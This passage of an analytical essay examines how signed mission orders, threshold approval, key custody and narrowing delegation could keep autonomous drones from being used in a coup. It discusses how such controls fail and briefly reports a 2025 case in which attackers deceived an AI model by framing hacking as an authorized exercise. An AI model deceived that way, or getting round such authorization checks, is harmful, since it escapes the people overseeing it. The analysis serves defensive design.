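A gate does not protect anyone from the people who control it. Suppose South Korea had possessed an autonomous force in 2024, and sending it to the Assembly had required signatures from the president, the defence minister and three senior commanders. If those commanders had been Kwak and the heads of the capital defence and counterintelligence commands, the order would probably have been valid, since the court convicted all three for their parts in the operation.

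A partial remedy may be to require new signatures for each change of mission, so that a signer who had gone along with the deployment would get another chance to refuse. By Kwak's account, he sent the troops, then balked when he heard what they were to do inside. But the capital defence commander relayed a similar order to remove lawmakers, so much would depend on whose signature was required.

Signers outside the group giving the orders would offer better protection. If the military lawyers had held a required key, their objection would have blocked the search of the election commission. A judge or legislator would be even more independent, but slower to reach and less familiar with military operations. Requiring the president's signature on all drone orders, however, would stop a loyal general from using drones to defend parliament against the president.

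Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. They hope that other powerful people would resist, and that many potential plotters would never try if they had no easy opportunity. They also warn against making machines defer completely to a committee that interprets their rules, because the committee could then stage the coup itself. Human soldiers, by contrast, would probably ignore a supreme court that suddenly claimed the right to govern.

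One compromise would be to require an outside signature only for missions on home soil and leave missions abroad to military signers. This would put the strictest control where a coup would happen and interfere little with a foreign war. But a country fighting off an invasion would then need a judge or legislator to approve its missions while the enemy was advancing.

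## How would a signed mission order work?

Besides its signatures, a signed mission order contains fields that each set a limit the weapon can check against its own clock, position, sensors or memory. The sample below is an invented order for the drones at the bridge.

### The fields and the checking rule

| Field | Sample entry | What the drone compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Corps panel, three of five signatures | The public keys in its memory |
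| Systems covered | Drones 101 to 140, software version 8.2 | Its own serial number and software |
| Area | Within 1 km of the north bridge, except the waterworks | Its position and the target's |
| Start and expiry | 0300 to 0700 on 14 May | Its clock |
| Permitted actions | Observe, follow, attack | The action it is about to take |
| Target classes | Military trucks, armoured vehicles | The output of its recognition software |
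| Maximum number of systems | 12 in the air at once | A count kept by the launch crew |
| Sequence number | 47 | The number of the last order it accepted |

The drone may act only if all of these conditions hold:

signatures valid AND time within the limits AND place within the area AND action on the list AND target class on the list

The system must also be one the order covers, and the order must be the latest one. A single failed condition blocks the action. At the ford, the signatures, time, action and target all pass, but the place fails. An attack that passes the check is not compulsory, and the rules of engagement may still forbid it.

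*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) defines a similar structure for AI agents in general, called a delegation envelope, which contains the actions that satisfy all of several conditions. An agent acts freely inside the envelope and asks a person at its boundary. Outside the envelope, it refers the decision to a higher authority or does nothing. A drone out of contact can't ask anyone, so it must treat the boundary as forbidden too.

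Some conditions are much easier to check than others. A drone can easily check its own serial number, but its position usually comes from satellite signals that an enemy can fake, and it can only estimate the class of a target. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, imagines a sensor that reports 95 per cent confidence that an object is an enemy truck when the enemy has put up cardboard cut-outs of wheels to fool it. One version of the delegation envelope requires more confidence for more serious actions. Signers might let a drone follow a truck at 80 per cent confidence but attack only at 99. The cardboard could still defeat this rule, because a fooled sensor can report very high confidence.

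A drone can't detect how many others are flying, so it can't enforce the limit of twelve by itself. Either somebody else has to keep count, or the signers have to list only twelve serial numbers. The sequence number keeps an enemy from reusing an old order by recording and rebroadcasting it. The old signatures would still be valid, but a drone that has accepted order 47 rejects anything numbered 47 or lower.

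### Drafting and signing

Someone first has to turn a plan into fields and rules. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) describes a method that the U.S. Naval Postgraduate School developed with the weapons maker Raytheon. Planners divide a mission into phases that can each end in success, failure or an exception, and draw a diagram of what the vehicle does next in each case. For example, it might start troubleshooting after a failed launch or wait for instructions after an exception.

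The planners write the result in a command language for unmanned vehicles and convert it into a Mission Execution Ontology, a set of defined terms with logical relations between them. Standard software can then find contradictions, such as an order to patrol the far bank without crossing the river. The planners then run the mission in a simulator. These checks can show that an order is consistent, but not that it is a good one.

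Devitt calls the equivalent document an advance control directive, after the directives in which patients state what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. Before a deployment, a commander would work through simulated missions with lawyers, engineers and other experts, slowing down very fast engagements and speeding up very slow ones so that people could judge each decision. The directive would describe the system, the conditions it can work in, the missions and limits authorized, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for what. It would also cover legal obligations, safety, the recovery of damaged machines and the records to keep.

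Devitt also acknowledges a problem with the medical comparison. Patients have used advance care directives since the 1970s, but a good deal of research has failed to link them to the outcomes that matter. Decisions near the end of life change quickly with a patient's condition, and earlier conversations rarely cover everything that might happen. War is no more predictable. Devitt replies that designers can restrict a machine to functions that people can plan for. This argument works well for narrow missions but less well for ambitious ones.

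The signers then have to know what they are signing. Devitt argues that a commander who receives selective information has not really consented, just as a misled patient has not. Software can also mislead a signer. A signature covers a string of characters, and the area may be a list of coordinates that nobody can picture, so the signer relies on software to draw the map. If someone has tampered with that software, a signer could see the bridge on the screen while signing coordinates for the parliament building. Signers could guard against this by using separate devices that different people maintain.

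### Threshold approval

Under threshold approval, an order is valid only if at least *k* of *n* designated people sign it. Suppose each of five signers is reachable with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance of reaching all five is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59 per cent. If the corps needs only three signatures, the chance of reaching enough signers rises to 99.1 per cent, because reaching exactly four (32.8 per cent) or exactly three (7.3 per cent) is also sufficient.

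| Signatures required | Chance of reaching enough signers | Conspirators who can authorize a mission | Refusals that can block one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.999% | 1 | 5 |
| 2 of 5 | 99.95% | 2 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 91.9% | 4 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 59.0% | 5 | 1 |

If an order needs *k* of *n* signatures, *k* conspirators can authorize a mission and *n* − *k* + 1 refusals can block one. Raising the threshold makes a coup harder but makes it easier for an enemy, or one stubborn signer, to paralyse the force. A three-of-five rule protects equally against both dangers, because it takes three people either to authorize a mission or to block one.

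The percentages assume that signers lose contact independently of one another, which is unlikely to hold in a crisis. If all five signers use the same network, and it works 90 per cent of the time, each is still reachable 90 per cent of the time. But when the network fails, it cuts off all five at once, so lowering the threshold doesn't help. When three of the five must sign, the risk that an order can't be signed rises from about one in 117 to one in ten. The failures would also tend to come during an attack, when the corps most needed new orders.

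Disloyalty can be correlated too. If each of the five signers independently has a 5 per cent chance of joining a plot, the chance that at least three join is about 0.12 per cent. But if one leader appoints all five for their personal loyalty, and that leader has a 5 per cent chance of attempting a coup, the chance of getting three signatures for it may be close to 5 per cent. The panel would then provide almost no more protection than requiring the leader's signature alone.

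Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, make the same point about layers of safeguards in general. If the layers fail independently, the chance that a harmful act gets past all of them is the product of its chances of getting past each one. Correlated failures raise that chance. They therefore want to spread safeguards across different mechanisms, AI models and organizations. For a signing panel, this would mean different sites, different networks and, above all, different people appointing its members.

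### Custody of the keys

Five signatures can come from fewer than five people. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) provides formal terms for this problem. A coalition has execution authority if it can bring about an action by at least one feasible route, and it is minimal if no smaller part of it could do the same. The important measure is the number of "trust domains", or parts of the system under separate control, that a route requires.

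If all five signers keep their private keys on one server, its administrator can sign for everyone. The minimal coalition then has one member, even though the order requires three signatures. A technician who can replace the public keys in the drones' memory has the same power, as does anyone who can install software that skips the signature check. A veto is also worthless if someone can get the drones to accept an order without the veto holder's consent.

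Each signer should therefore keep a private key in a tamper-resistant device that signs without revealing the key. The corps would need reserve signers and a way to replace a key when a signer dies, changes jobs or loses their device. Changing the list of trusted public keys should require at least as many signatures as launching a mission, since anyone who controls the list can appoint new signers.

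Blycha and colleagues would split the credential for certain acts into shares held on separately administered systems. Such an act could go ahead only when enough systems contributed their shares. Brutzman and colleagues recommend an existing standard for digital signatures but treat key distribution as a separate matter. Key distribution is a large part of the work, because a corps would have to manage keys for hundreds of drones and many officers in wartime.

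### Narrowing delegation

A panel at corps headquarters would cause the delays that mission command tries to avoid if it had to sign every mission. With narrowing delegation, the panel can instead pass authority down a chain in which each recipient can tighten the limits but not loosen them.

Suppose three of the five corps signers give a brigade authority over 200 numbered drones for 48 hours. The brigade may use them against military vehicles and artillery anywhere in a district of 30 by 20 kilometres, except the town centre. The brigade commander signs over authority for 40 of these drones to B Company for 12 hours, to use only against military vehicles along the river between the railway and the canal. The captain then signs the bridge order, which covers 12 drones for four hours.

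The drones receive all three documents. They check each signature and confirm that the captain's limits fit inside the company's, the company's inside the brigade's, and the brigade's inside those the corps panel signed. If the captain added artillery to the target list, the drones would reject the order. NATO commanders already may not delegate more authority than they received, and under this system the drones enforce that rule.

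The ford lies within the company's stretch of river, so the captain can now sign order 48 and send the drones there, as long as the local radio link to the drones works. Nobody has to reach the battalion, the brigade or the corps. If the trucks crossed ten kilometres away, the captain would have to ask the brigade, which could still act without the corps.

A brigade authorized to launch 200 drones could authorize each of five companies to launch 200. Each company's limit would fit within the brigade's, but together the companies could launch 1,000. The corps can prevent this by listing each drone's serial number in its grant, because no subdivision can add to the list. Blycha and colleagues likewise propose overall ceilings for groups of agents, because a document that governs one agent does not measure what the group is doing.

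Delegation also weakens the panel. Once the corps has signed, one brigade commander controls 200 drones for two days. Only the limits the panel wrote then protect against a coup, unless it also requires a second signature lower in the chain of command. Drones confined to a district at the front would be of little use to a plotter, but they would be very dangerous in a district that includes the capital.

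### Checking the order on the device

Burak Oktenli, a researcher on authority in autonomous systems, argues in a June 2026 article for the Modern War Institute against relying on the AI system that flies the drone to perform the check. Oktenli's example is a cyberattack disclosed in November 2025, in which attackers linked to a state got an AI model to do most of the work of attacking about thirty organizations by telling it that it was taking part in an authorized defensive exercise. A false story about its orders might deceive a drone's AI in the same way.

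Oktenli would put the check in a separate mechanism at the point of action, preferably anchored in hardware that the AI does not control. Before a high-stakes action, the system would pause for a fixed period and abort if no authorization arrived. The authority required would also depend on the target. A drone might reposition itself or collect data freely, but a strike near protected civilian infrastructure would need a person's approval. The most sensitive targets would therefore need approval for each engagement, in addition to whatever the mission order required.

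Oktenli also points out that any rule that judges actions one at a time can miss serious harm that builds up from steps that each look harmless. Robots sent to block the doors of a parliament might pass every check on movement. Matching authority to the target helps only if someone has marked the parliament as sensitive. Limits on numbers and total time would help, but signers who read the whole order are more likely to notice the pattern.

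The software for such a check already exists in simple forms. *Computation Is Not Authority* (2026), a draft circulated through the IETF, an internet standards body, describes a control that verifies authority for a particular act just before it takes effect. The draft includes a working reference implementation with measured delays, designed for acts such as payments and data exports. A weapon, however, can be physically captured, which gives an enemy time to cut the wire between the check and the trigger.

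### Amending, revoking and recording orders

An amendment is a new order with a higher sequence number. Anyone in the chain can narrow their own grant, but only someone who holds the wider authority can widen it. Blycha and colleagues apply this principle even to software that learns from an officer's past decisions. The software may tighten an agent's limits or ask for another approval, but it may never loosen those limits. In practice, though, some drones may miss the amendment and keep following order 47 while the rest follow order 48.

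A revocation cancels an order before it expires, and revoking the brigade's authority also cancels every order issued under it. A revocation takes effect only when the drone receives it, so a drone out of contact can keep acting on a cancelled order until that order expires. Blycha and colleagues would also revoke authority when a system's model changes without approval. This is sensible because the signers agreed to send a particular system and may know nothing about the new version.

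The corps must also decide how many signatures it takes to revoke an order. If one is enough, a loyal officer can stop a coup, but a traitor can ground the drones during an invasion. If it takes three, plotters who have won over three of the five signers can authorize the mission and prevent its cancellation. A possible compromise is to let one person suspend an order for an hour while the others decide.

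The drones record each decision and send the records back when they regain contact. Brutzman and colleagues suggest keeping every order in a blockchain, a shared record in which any later deletion or alteration shows up. They imagine an enemy who captures a drone, disables its safeguards and uses it to attack a neutral ship. An unbroken record of the orders sent would help the drone's owners show that they had not authorized the attack. But the record can support their case only if no orders could have been sent outside it. The example also assumes that an enemy with physical control of a drone can defeat the check, so the record is useful mainly after the check has failed.

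### How the published designs differ

| Design | What people approve | Who approves it | Where the limits apply | Built or tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission Execution Ontology (Brutzman and colleagues) | A phase-by-phase mission order with a digital signature | The commander | Logic checks before issue, then the vehicle's mission software | Four missions modelled, with simulations; field tests of signed orders only recommended |
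| Advance control directive (Devitt) | A directive on permitted missions, limits and responsibilities | The commander who prepares it, with a higher commander accepting ultimate responsibility | In the autonomous system, by means left open | Nothing built |
| Authority check outside the model (Oktenli) | Permission to act, with no particular document prescribed | A person, for high-stakes actions | A separate mechanism, preferably anchored in hardware | A requirement only |
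| Autonomy Under Law Architecture (Blycha and colleagues) | The mission plan, rules of engagement and commander's intent, as machine-readable legal documents | The approving officer, plus others for certain attacks | A chip on the vehicle and a remote server | A fictional scenario; simulation under way |

The Naval Postgraduate School has done the most practical work. It ran earlier mission-control software on an unmanned submarine at sea in the 1990s. For the 2020 study, its researchers modelled a search for a sailor overboard, the tracking of a lifeboat, a pirate attack and an enemy decoy on a hospital ship. They had adapted software for digital signatures and thought it feasible to combine signatures with compression and encryption, but had only partly demonstrated the combination. They recommended using a signed order to control an armed vehicle in the field, but had not yet done so.

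The Autonomy Under Law Architecture, published in November 2026, comes closest to the order described here. A planner writes an ordinary operation order and pairs its paragraphs with rules that a machine can apply. The mission plan can fix an area, a period and classes of target, and each delegation comes with a narrower credential. In the fictional scenario, an unarmed search-and-rescue drone flies through mountains where it is likely to lose its link. Four clauses run on a chip in the drone and can block a manoeuvre. Two more run on the remote server after the drone reconnects, so they can only check what it has already done. The simulation is meant to measure how harm falls as more AI agents join the system, and the paper leaves lethal weapons to a later one.

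None of the four designs requires a panel to approve the mission itself, the safeguard that people worried about coups want. They mostly aim to keep a loyal commander in control of a machine and accountable for it. The Autonomy Under Law Architecture comes closest, because it can require separate approvals from a commander and a legal officer for certain classes of attack, and could presumably do the same for a launch. But software issues these approvals by applying clauses each officer accepted earlier, so two approvals don't mean that two people reviewed the case unless those clauses refer it to a person.

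### What a valid signature proves

If the signers have kept control of their keys, a valid signature proves that they approved the exact text of the order and makes it hard for them to deny having done so later.

The signature does not prove that a particular attack complied with the order. *Toward cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) says of AI agents in general that existing methods can establish an agent's identity and delegate authority to it without showing that a specific request satisfies the policy in its actual context. At the bridge, showing that an attack complied depends on the drone's clock, navigation and recognition software. Circumstances can also change after signing. If civilians flee the town in captured army trucks at 0500, an order signed at midnight still lists military trucks as targets.

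A signature also doesn't show that the order is lawful or wise. In the hospital ship scenario, an enemy makes the ship appear to be sending out a warship's signals. A commander could validly sign either of two versions of the mission. In one, a swarm of robots counterattacks at once and commits a war crime. In the other, a person must confirm the target's identity before the robots use lethal force, and the ship survives.

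Finally, the signature does not ensure that the order is narrow. Blycha and colleagues concede that anything the clauses omit remains unconstrained. Fields that are set too broadly have the same effect. An order covering the whole country, every kind of vehicle and an entire year would pass the same cryptographic check as the order for the bridge.

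## Why does a broad statement of intent constrain so little?

Suppose a panel signs an instruction to "restore order in the capital". The drones that receive it can check fixed limits such as place and time, but verifying the signatures doesn't show whether an action would restore order. Clearing a barricade from a hospital entrance might, and a president who has just declared martial law might think that keeping lawmakers out of parliament would too. The signatures are equally valid in both cases, and the wording rules out almost nothing.

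Human officers get more out of the same words because they know their commander and can ask questions. The U.S. Army wants commanders to write their own intent and, when possible, deliver it in person so that subordinates can clear up specific points. Even so, intent often confuses people. Captain Bill Shafley writes in *Put the Commander back in Commander's Intent* that he and the staff of a destroyer squadron worked hard on the format of its orders, but he still had to summarize each one in plain language for the other commanders. His model of good intent is Admiral Nimitz's letter before the Battle of Midway, which told two admirals in five sentences to avoid attack unless they knew they could win. A device that checks orders could not apply that instruction, which relied on the admirals' experience.

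### Two error rates

An order can permit harmful actions or block useful ones. To compare orders, one can list the actions a force might take, sort them into harmful and useful, and work out two shares:

harm admitted = harmful actions the order admits ÷ all harmful actions on the list

use blocked = useful actions the order blocks ÷ all useful actions on the list

An order that permits everything scores 100 per cent on the first measure and zero on the second, while a force with no valid order scores the reverse.

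In the following invented example, 40 armed drones defend the northern approach to a capital. An enemy army is advancing down a highway that crosses a bridge 18 kilometres north of the city's ring road. Parliament and the national broadcaster are in the city centre. Both armies use the same model of tank. The panel can sign one of three orders:

- **Purpose only:** "Protect the capital from hostile forces."
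- **Purpose with limits:** The same sentence, but for 48 hours only, and only between the ring road and a line 25 kilometres north of it. The drones may watch anything there but attack only military vehicles and artillery.
- **Fixed task list:** Attack military vehicles crossing the highway bridge, and attack artillery in a quarry 20 kilometres north.

| Possible action | Purpose only | Purpose with limits | Fixed task list |
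|---|---|---|---|
| **Useful to the defence** | | | |
| 1. Attack enemy tanks on the highway bridge | Admitted | Admitted | Admitted |
| 2. Attack enemy artillery in the quarry | Admitted | Admitted | Admitted |
| 3. Attack enemy tanks on a forest track 12 km north | Admitted | Admitted | Blocked |
| 4. Follow enemy trucks to a fuel dump 22 km north | Admitted | Admitted | Blocked |
| 5. Attack rocket launchers shelling the city from 30 km north | Admitted | Blocked | Blocked |
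| 6. Attack enemy tanks that have reached the northern suburbs, inside the ring road | Admitted | Blocked | Blocked |
| **Useful to someone seizing power** | | | |
| 7. Attack a loyal brigade's tanks on the highway bridge as they come to protect parliament | Admitted | Admitted | Admitted |
| 8. Track lawmakers driving back to the city, 5 km north | Admitted | Admitted | Blocked |
| 9. Attack a bus full of protesters on the same road | Admitted | Blocked | Blocked |
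| 10. Hover over parliament to frighten lawmakers away | Admitted | Blocked | Blocked |
| 11. Attack police cars guarding the broadcaster | Admitted | Blocked | Blocked |
| 12. Follow opposition leaders around the city centre | Admitted | Blocked | Blocked |
| **Harm admitted** | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| **Use blocked** | 0 of 6 (0%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |

The purpose-only order allows all twelve actions because it gives the drones nothing to check, unless their software can interpret the purpose. A commander who wanted power could call the loyal brigade, the protesters and the police "hostile forces". The limits stop four of the six harmful actions, three because of where they happen and one because a bus is not a military vehicle. But they also stop the drones from reaching the rocket launchers or the tanks in the suburbs.

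All three orders allow the attack on the loyal brigade. The drones can recognize a tank but can't tell whether its crew is loyal. Identification codes for friendly vehicles would help, but a plotter who managed the codes could leave the brigade out.

A different list of actions would give different percentages. But with any list, narrowing an order can never allow more harmful actions or block fewer useful ones, so the panel always has to trade preventing harm against permitting useful actions.

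How it should trade them depends on which danger is more likely. Let *p* be the chance that someone tries to seize power with the drones, and *q* the chance that the enemy attacks from the north. Assume that a coup and a lost battle would be equally damaging, and that the damage grows in proportion to the two shares. The expected loss is then proportional to

*p* × (harm admitted) + *q* × (use blocked)

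This comes to *p* for the purpose-only order, *p*/3 + *q*/3 for the order with limits, and *p*/6 + 2*q*/3 for the task list. The purpose-only order is best if an enemy attack is more than twice as likely as a coup, the task list is best if a coup is more than twice as likely as an attack, and the order with limits is best in between. When enemy tanks are already on the highway, a panel that trusts its commander has good reason to sign the broadest order, so a plotter would do best to ask for one then.

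The assumption of proportional damage may exaggerate the difference between broad and narrow orders. A plotter might need only one of the six harmful actions. If destroying the loyal brigade were enough to win, even the task list would offer no protection.

### Open texture

The panel may not be able to solve this by wording the purpose more carefully. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that general words have clear cases and doubtful ones. A rule against vehicles in a park plainly covers a motor car, but it is less clear whether it covers a bicycle or a child's electric toy car. Hart called this the open texture of rules.

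Better drafting can reduce the doubtful cases but not eliminate them, because rule-makers cannot foresee every situation. Hart added that they have not decided what they want in the situations they did not foresee. The people who banned vehicles to keep the park quiet never chose between quiet and the pleasure of children with toy cars, so someone has to make that choice when the first toy car arrives.

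A panel that signs an order to "protect the capital from hostile forces" clearly means invading tanks, but it may never have considered rioters, a mutinous police unit or a general who refuses the president's orders. If one of these cases arises, whoever controls the drones will decide what the panel meant.

Limits have some open texture too. "Military vehicle" is a general term, and an army ambulance is a doubtful case. A line on a map leaves much less to argue about, but it can still give the wrong answer. Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher who debated Hart in 1958, imagined people mounting a working army truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but keeping it out would do nothing for the peace of the park. Schauer (2008) writes in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* that Fuller used this case to insist that a rule's language alone could never determine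 a legal outcome. A judge can follow Fuller and consider the rule's purpose, but a device that compares coordinates would keep the truck out. In the same way, the drones at the bridge would let the enemy cross at the ford.

Hart described how legal systems cope with open texture. A legislature can set a vague standard, such as a "fair rate" for an industry to charge, and have a specialized body turn it into detailed rules before anyone faces a penalty. It can also require reasonable care and leave courts to decide afterwards whether someone took it. A purpose-only order resembles the duty of reasonable care, but the later correction may never come. Courts can make a careless driver pay damages, but they can do little about a successful coup, especially if the plotters have replaced the judges.

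### General warrants

In the 1760s, English courts faced permissions that were genuine but almost unlimited. In 1763 Lord Halifax, a secretary of state, issued a warrant to find whoever had written, printed and published issue 45 of *The North Briton*, a satirical journal that had attacked the government. The warrant named no suspects. The government's messengers used it to search at least five houses, arrest 49 people, most of them innocent, and take thousands of books and papers, according to the vLex encyclopedia entry *Fourth Amendment, Historical Origins of*.

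John Wilkes, a member of Parliament whose house the messengers had searched, sued an official who had gone with them. Halifax really had issued the warrant, but the chief justice objected that it gave the messengers a "discretionary power" to search wherever their suspicions fell, according to the trial report reprinted in The Founders' Constitution's *Wilkes v. Wood*. The jury awarded Wilkes £1,000. In *Entick v. Carrington* (1765), the same judge considered a warrant to seize a writer's papers. An extract in *Records of Judicial Cases* quotes his objection to the word "papers": "The word is general, and there is nothing in the warrant to confine it." The phrase "hostile forces" is too general in the same way.

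American law turned this objection into a requirement. In *Frisbie v. Butler* (1787), included in The Founders' Constitution, a Connecticut court considered a warrant to search every place and arrest every person the complainant suspected, and called it "clearly illegal". The Fourth Amendment, ratified in 1791, requires warrants to describe particularly the place to be searched and the people or things to be seized. Judges usually look at how much ground a search covers and how long it lasts, and a drone could check both limits too.

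A recent case suggests that limits on place and time may not be enough. After a robbery at a Virginia credit union in 2019, police got a warrant for Google's records of phones within 150 metres of the building during a one-hour period. The warrant also let officers obtain more data about some of these phones, including where they had gone outside the circle, and then the names of some of their users. Its only guidance on choosing the phones was that officers would "attempt to narrow down the list". Officers first asked for further data on all 19 phones and cut the request to nine because Google insisted.

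In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the majority ruled that obtaining this data was a search, but left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was specific enough. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, would have held that at least the later steps were not specific enough. In her view, they gave officers a "roving commission" to collect more data without justifying it to a magistrate. An appeals court in New Orleans had gone further in a separate case, ruling that all such warrants are forbidden general warrants, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

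The drones' order with limits leaves a similar gap because it fixes an area and a period but lets the commander choose which tanks to destroy and which cars to track. Mission command is meant to give the commander that choice, so a panel that adopted the strictest view of warrants would end up with something close to the task list. Refusing a commander an order could also mean losing a city, a greater loss than the evidence police might lose when refused a warrant.

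### Why orders become broader

Each new signature takes time, so commanders have reason to ask for wording that will not need amending. Suppose the drones must wait 30 minutes while three signatures are collected. They would lose three hours a day if a narrow order becomes outdated every four hours, but only half an hour if a broad order needs replacing once a day.

Experience also tends to push the panel toward broader orders. A commander can report every rocket launcher that escaped because it was beyond the line, but nobody can identify a coup that the line prevented, so after enough such reports the panel will probably move the line outward. A headquarters with time to spare may be tempted to micromanage instead, but an overloaded panel in a major war is unlikely to want more orders to sign.

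Broad permissions can also become customary. The defenders of Halifax's warrant cited decades of similar warrants from the same office. The chief justice replied that long practice could not make an illegal power legal. Geofence warrants, the kind used in the Virginia case, spread much faster. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that Google received its first in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

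A panel might therefore keep its power to refuse while losing control in practice. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. In their model, a superior and a subordinate each put effort into investigating possible projects, and the subordinate proposes one. The superior has probability *E* of learning enough to judge the projects, and the subordinate has probability *e*. An informed superior picks the project it prefers. An uninformed superior approves the subordinate's proposal, because a project picked blindly could be worse and the two want the same project with probability *α*. The subordinate then has real authority, even though the superior gives the approval.

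A simple version of the model gives the chance that the superior approves a project it would not have chosen:

(1 − *E*) × *e* × (1 − *α*)

Suppose a commander understands the options 90 per cent of the time, a careful panel understands 80 per cent of the orders it signs, and a busy panel understands 20 per cent. If the commander is loyal and wants what the panel wants nine times in ten, unwanted missions get through 1.8 per cent of the time under the careful panel and 7.2 per cent under the busy one. If the commander is a plotter who wants what the panel wants only one time in ten, the figures are 16 and 65 per cent. The busy panel could work with loyal commanders for years and see little harm in signing quickly. In the model, the superior knows how closely the subordinate's interests match its own, but a panel dealing with a plotter would not know this.

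Aghion and Tirole identify several conditions that give subordinates more real authority, and a war could produce most of them. A superior with many subordinates learns less about each one's proposals. A superior who must decide urgently investigates less and is more likely to approve whatever a subordinate proposes. When several superiors want the same thing, each may leave the checking to the others, so five like-minded signers might read an order less carefully than one would. Signers with conflicting interests have more reason to read it themselves, which is another argument for having different people appoint them.

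Giving up some control also has a benefit in the model. Subordinates who expect a superior to overrule them put less effort into finding good options, and those whose aims differ from the superior's may share less of what they know. If a panel scrutinized every detail, commanders could stop looking for opportunities and tell it as little as possible.

### Signing the limits and leaving the method free

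Officers trained in mission command could object that nobody should issue an order that states only a purpose. The U.S. Army's mission orders also assign units, tasks and coordinating instructions, and the Army warns against orders too general to give enough direction. Its manual gives the example of Ulysses S. Grant's April 1864 letter to William T. Sherman, which told him to break up the opposing Confederate army, get as far as he could into enemy country and do all the damage he could to its war resources, in whatever way he chose. But Grant also asked for Sherman's plan as early as possible, and Sherman sent one six days after the date of Grant's letter.

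This objection is correct, but armies write control measures mainly to coordinate loyal units. The U.S. Army wants these measures to restrict freedom of action as little as possible. A boundary that keeps two companies from shooting at each other could still run through a government district.

Human commanders also sometimes ignore such measures. When German tanks moved through the Ardennes in May 1940, some commanders disregarded their assigned routes, which risked disrupting the whole advance. On the second day their superior, General von Kleist, threatened offenders with the death penalty. Yet Heinz Guderian, one of his corps commanders, achieved a great deal that week while ignoring several of Kleist's directives. A device that enforced every limit would have prevented the traffic problems, but it might also have prevented some of Guderian's successes. The U.S. Army concludes that the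 right degree of control changed when the Germans reached the river Meuse, where they needed to cross quickly and junior leaders had to improvise.

This suggests a compromise in which the panel signs only limits, like those in the bridge order, and the local commander decides the method without further approval, including routes, formations, timing and which permitted targets to attack first.

The order would still state the purpose so that people could judge the limits against it, but the drones would not treat it as permission. American warrant law similarly separates the justification for a search from its limits. Police must give a magistrate good reason to expect that the search will find evidence, and the search must then be "carefully tailored to its justifications", a phrase the Supreme Court repeated in *Chatrie*. A signer could likewise ask why defending the northern approach requires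 flights over parliament, whereas an order that stated only the purpose would contain no specific limit to question.

Aghion and Tirole's analysis supports this division of labour. They find that superiors are more likely to delegate decisions that matter relatively little to them and a lot to their subordinates. A panel guarding against a coup has little reason to care whether the drones watch the forest track or the quarry first, but the commander cares very much. Both care whether armed drones can enter the city.

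### Keeping the drones out of the capital

In the example, the ring road limit does the most to prevent a coup, but it also stops the drones from attacking enemy tanks in the northern suburbs. If the panel extended the area to the whole city, the drones could attack those tanks, and the limits would block only one useful action instead of two. But the drones could also hover over parliament and follow opposition leaders, so the limits would allow four harmful actions instead of two.

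A better line would follow the government district instead of the ring road. The drones could then fight in the suburbs but not enter the centre, so the rule would block only one useful action and allow no more harm than before. This fits Hart's account of where firm rules work best. He argued that a simple rule against killing works because very few circumstances outweigh the importance of protecting life, and the law can list the exceptions. Similarly, there are few good reasons to send armed drones over a parliament, but many to send them over a suburb during an invasion.

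One of those few reasons is an enemy landing troops beside the parliament at the start of the war. Human soldiers would have to defend the district without the drones, or the panel would need a way to lift the ban. An article from the Modern War Institute proposes that an autonomous weapon's permissions should shrink at once when a required condition fails, but widen again only after lasting evidence, independent confirmation or new input from an operator. Applied to the district, this rule would require new signatures before the drones could operate there, whatever their sensors detected. But a plotter could stage an attack on parliament to obtain those signatures, much as the officers of the Kwantung Army staged one on their own railway.

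The ban would also not apply outside the district, so a plotter could cut off the government by controlling the surrounding roads without sending any drones inside.

### Many small missions

Suppose the panel wants fewer interruptions and lets a brigade commander launch small missions without new signatures. Each mission may use up to eight armed drones for up to six hours, anywhere outside the government district. Five main roads lead into the district, and the commander issues five orders, each sending eight drones to watch one road. Every order is within the limits, but together they put 40 armed drones around the government district, and the commander can issue five more orders after six hours.

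The Supreme Court raised a similar problem in *Chatrie*. The government had argued that obtaining location data for a short period was not a search. The Court asked what would happen if the limit were six hours and an officer requested data from 6 a.m. to noon, then again from 12:30 to 6:30 p.m. It also asked whether separate federal and state investigations would double the allowance.

The panel could limit total flying time as well as the length of each mission. That would stop a long blockade but perhaps not a coup. In Seoul, lawmakers voted down martial law just over two and a half hours after the president declared it. Forty drones flying for that long would use about 103 drone-hours, little more than the 96 used by two ordinary missions of eight drones for six hours each. Any allowance large enough for a normal day's fighting would cover that flying time.

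A cap on how many drones can fly at once would work better. If the commander could keep only 16 in the air without new signatures, they could watch only two of the five roads at the full strength of eight drones each. They could spread the drones over more roads, but three over a road would be less intimidating than eight and easier for loyal troops to shoot down. The cap would be a handicap if the enemy attacked in several places at once and the commander needed all 40.

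Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement that might reduce this problem, in which a subordinate can act without prior approval and the superior can intervene later, at some loss. A commander could launch all 40 drones at once, and the panel could recall them if it objected. This would suit honest mistakes, because the panel would intervene only when the damage seemed serious enough to justify the disruption. It is much weaker against a coup, since the plotters could arrest the panel before it acted.

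A cap for a single brigade would also not limit what two commanders could do together. A cap for the whole force would cover them both, but if the enemy jammed the radios, nobody could keep a shared count. Each commander would then have to stay within a fixed quota, even if one had drones to spare and another was losing the battle.

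## Can a machine be given a commander's intent?

A drone that checks only its limits makes no use of the purpose written in its order. Some officers and companies want to build one that could also use the purpose, which would make it much more like the captain at the ford. It would have to match how well human officers use purpose, and they may do this less well than doctrine suggests.

### How well do officers read intent?

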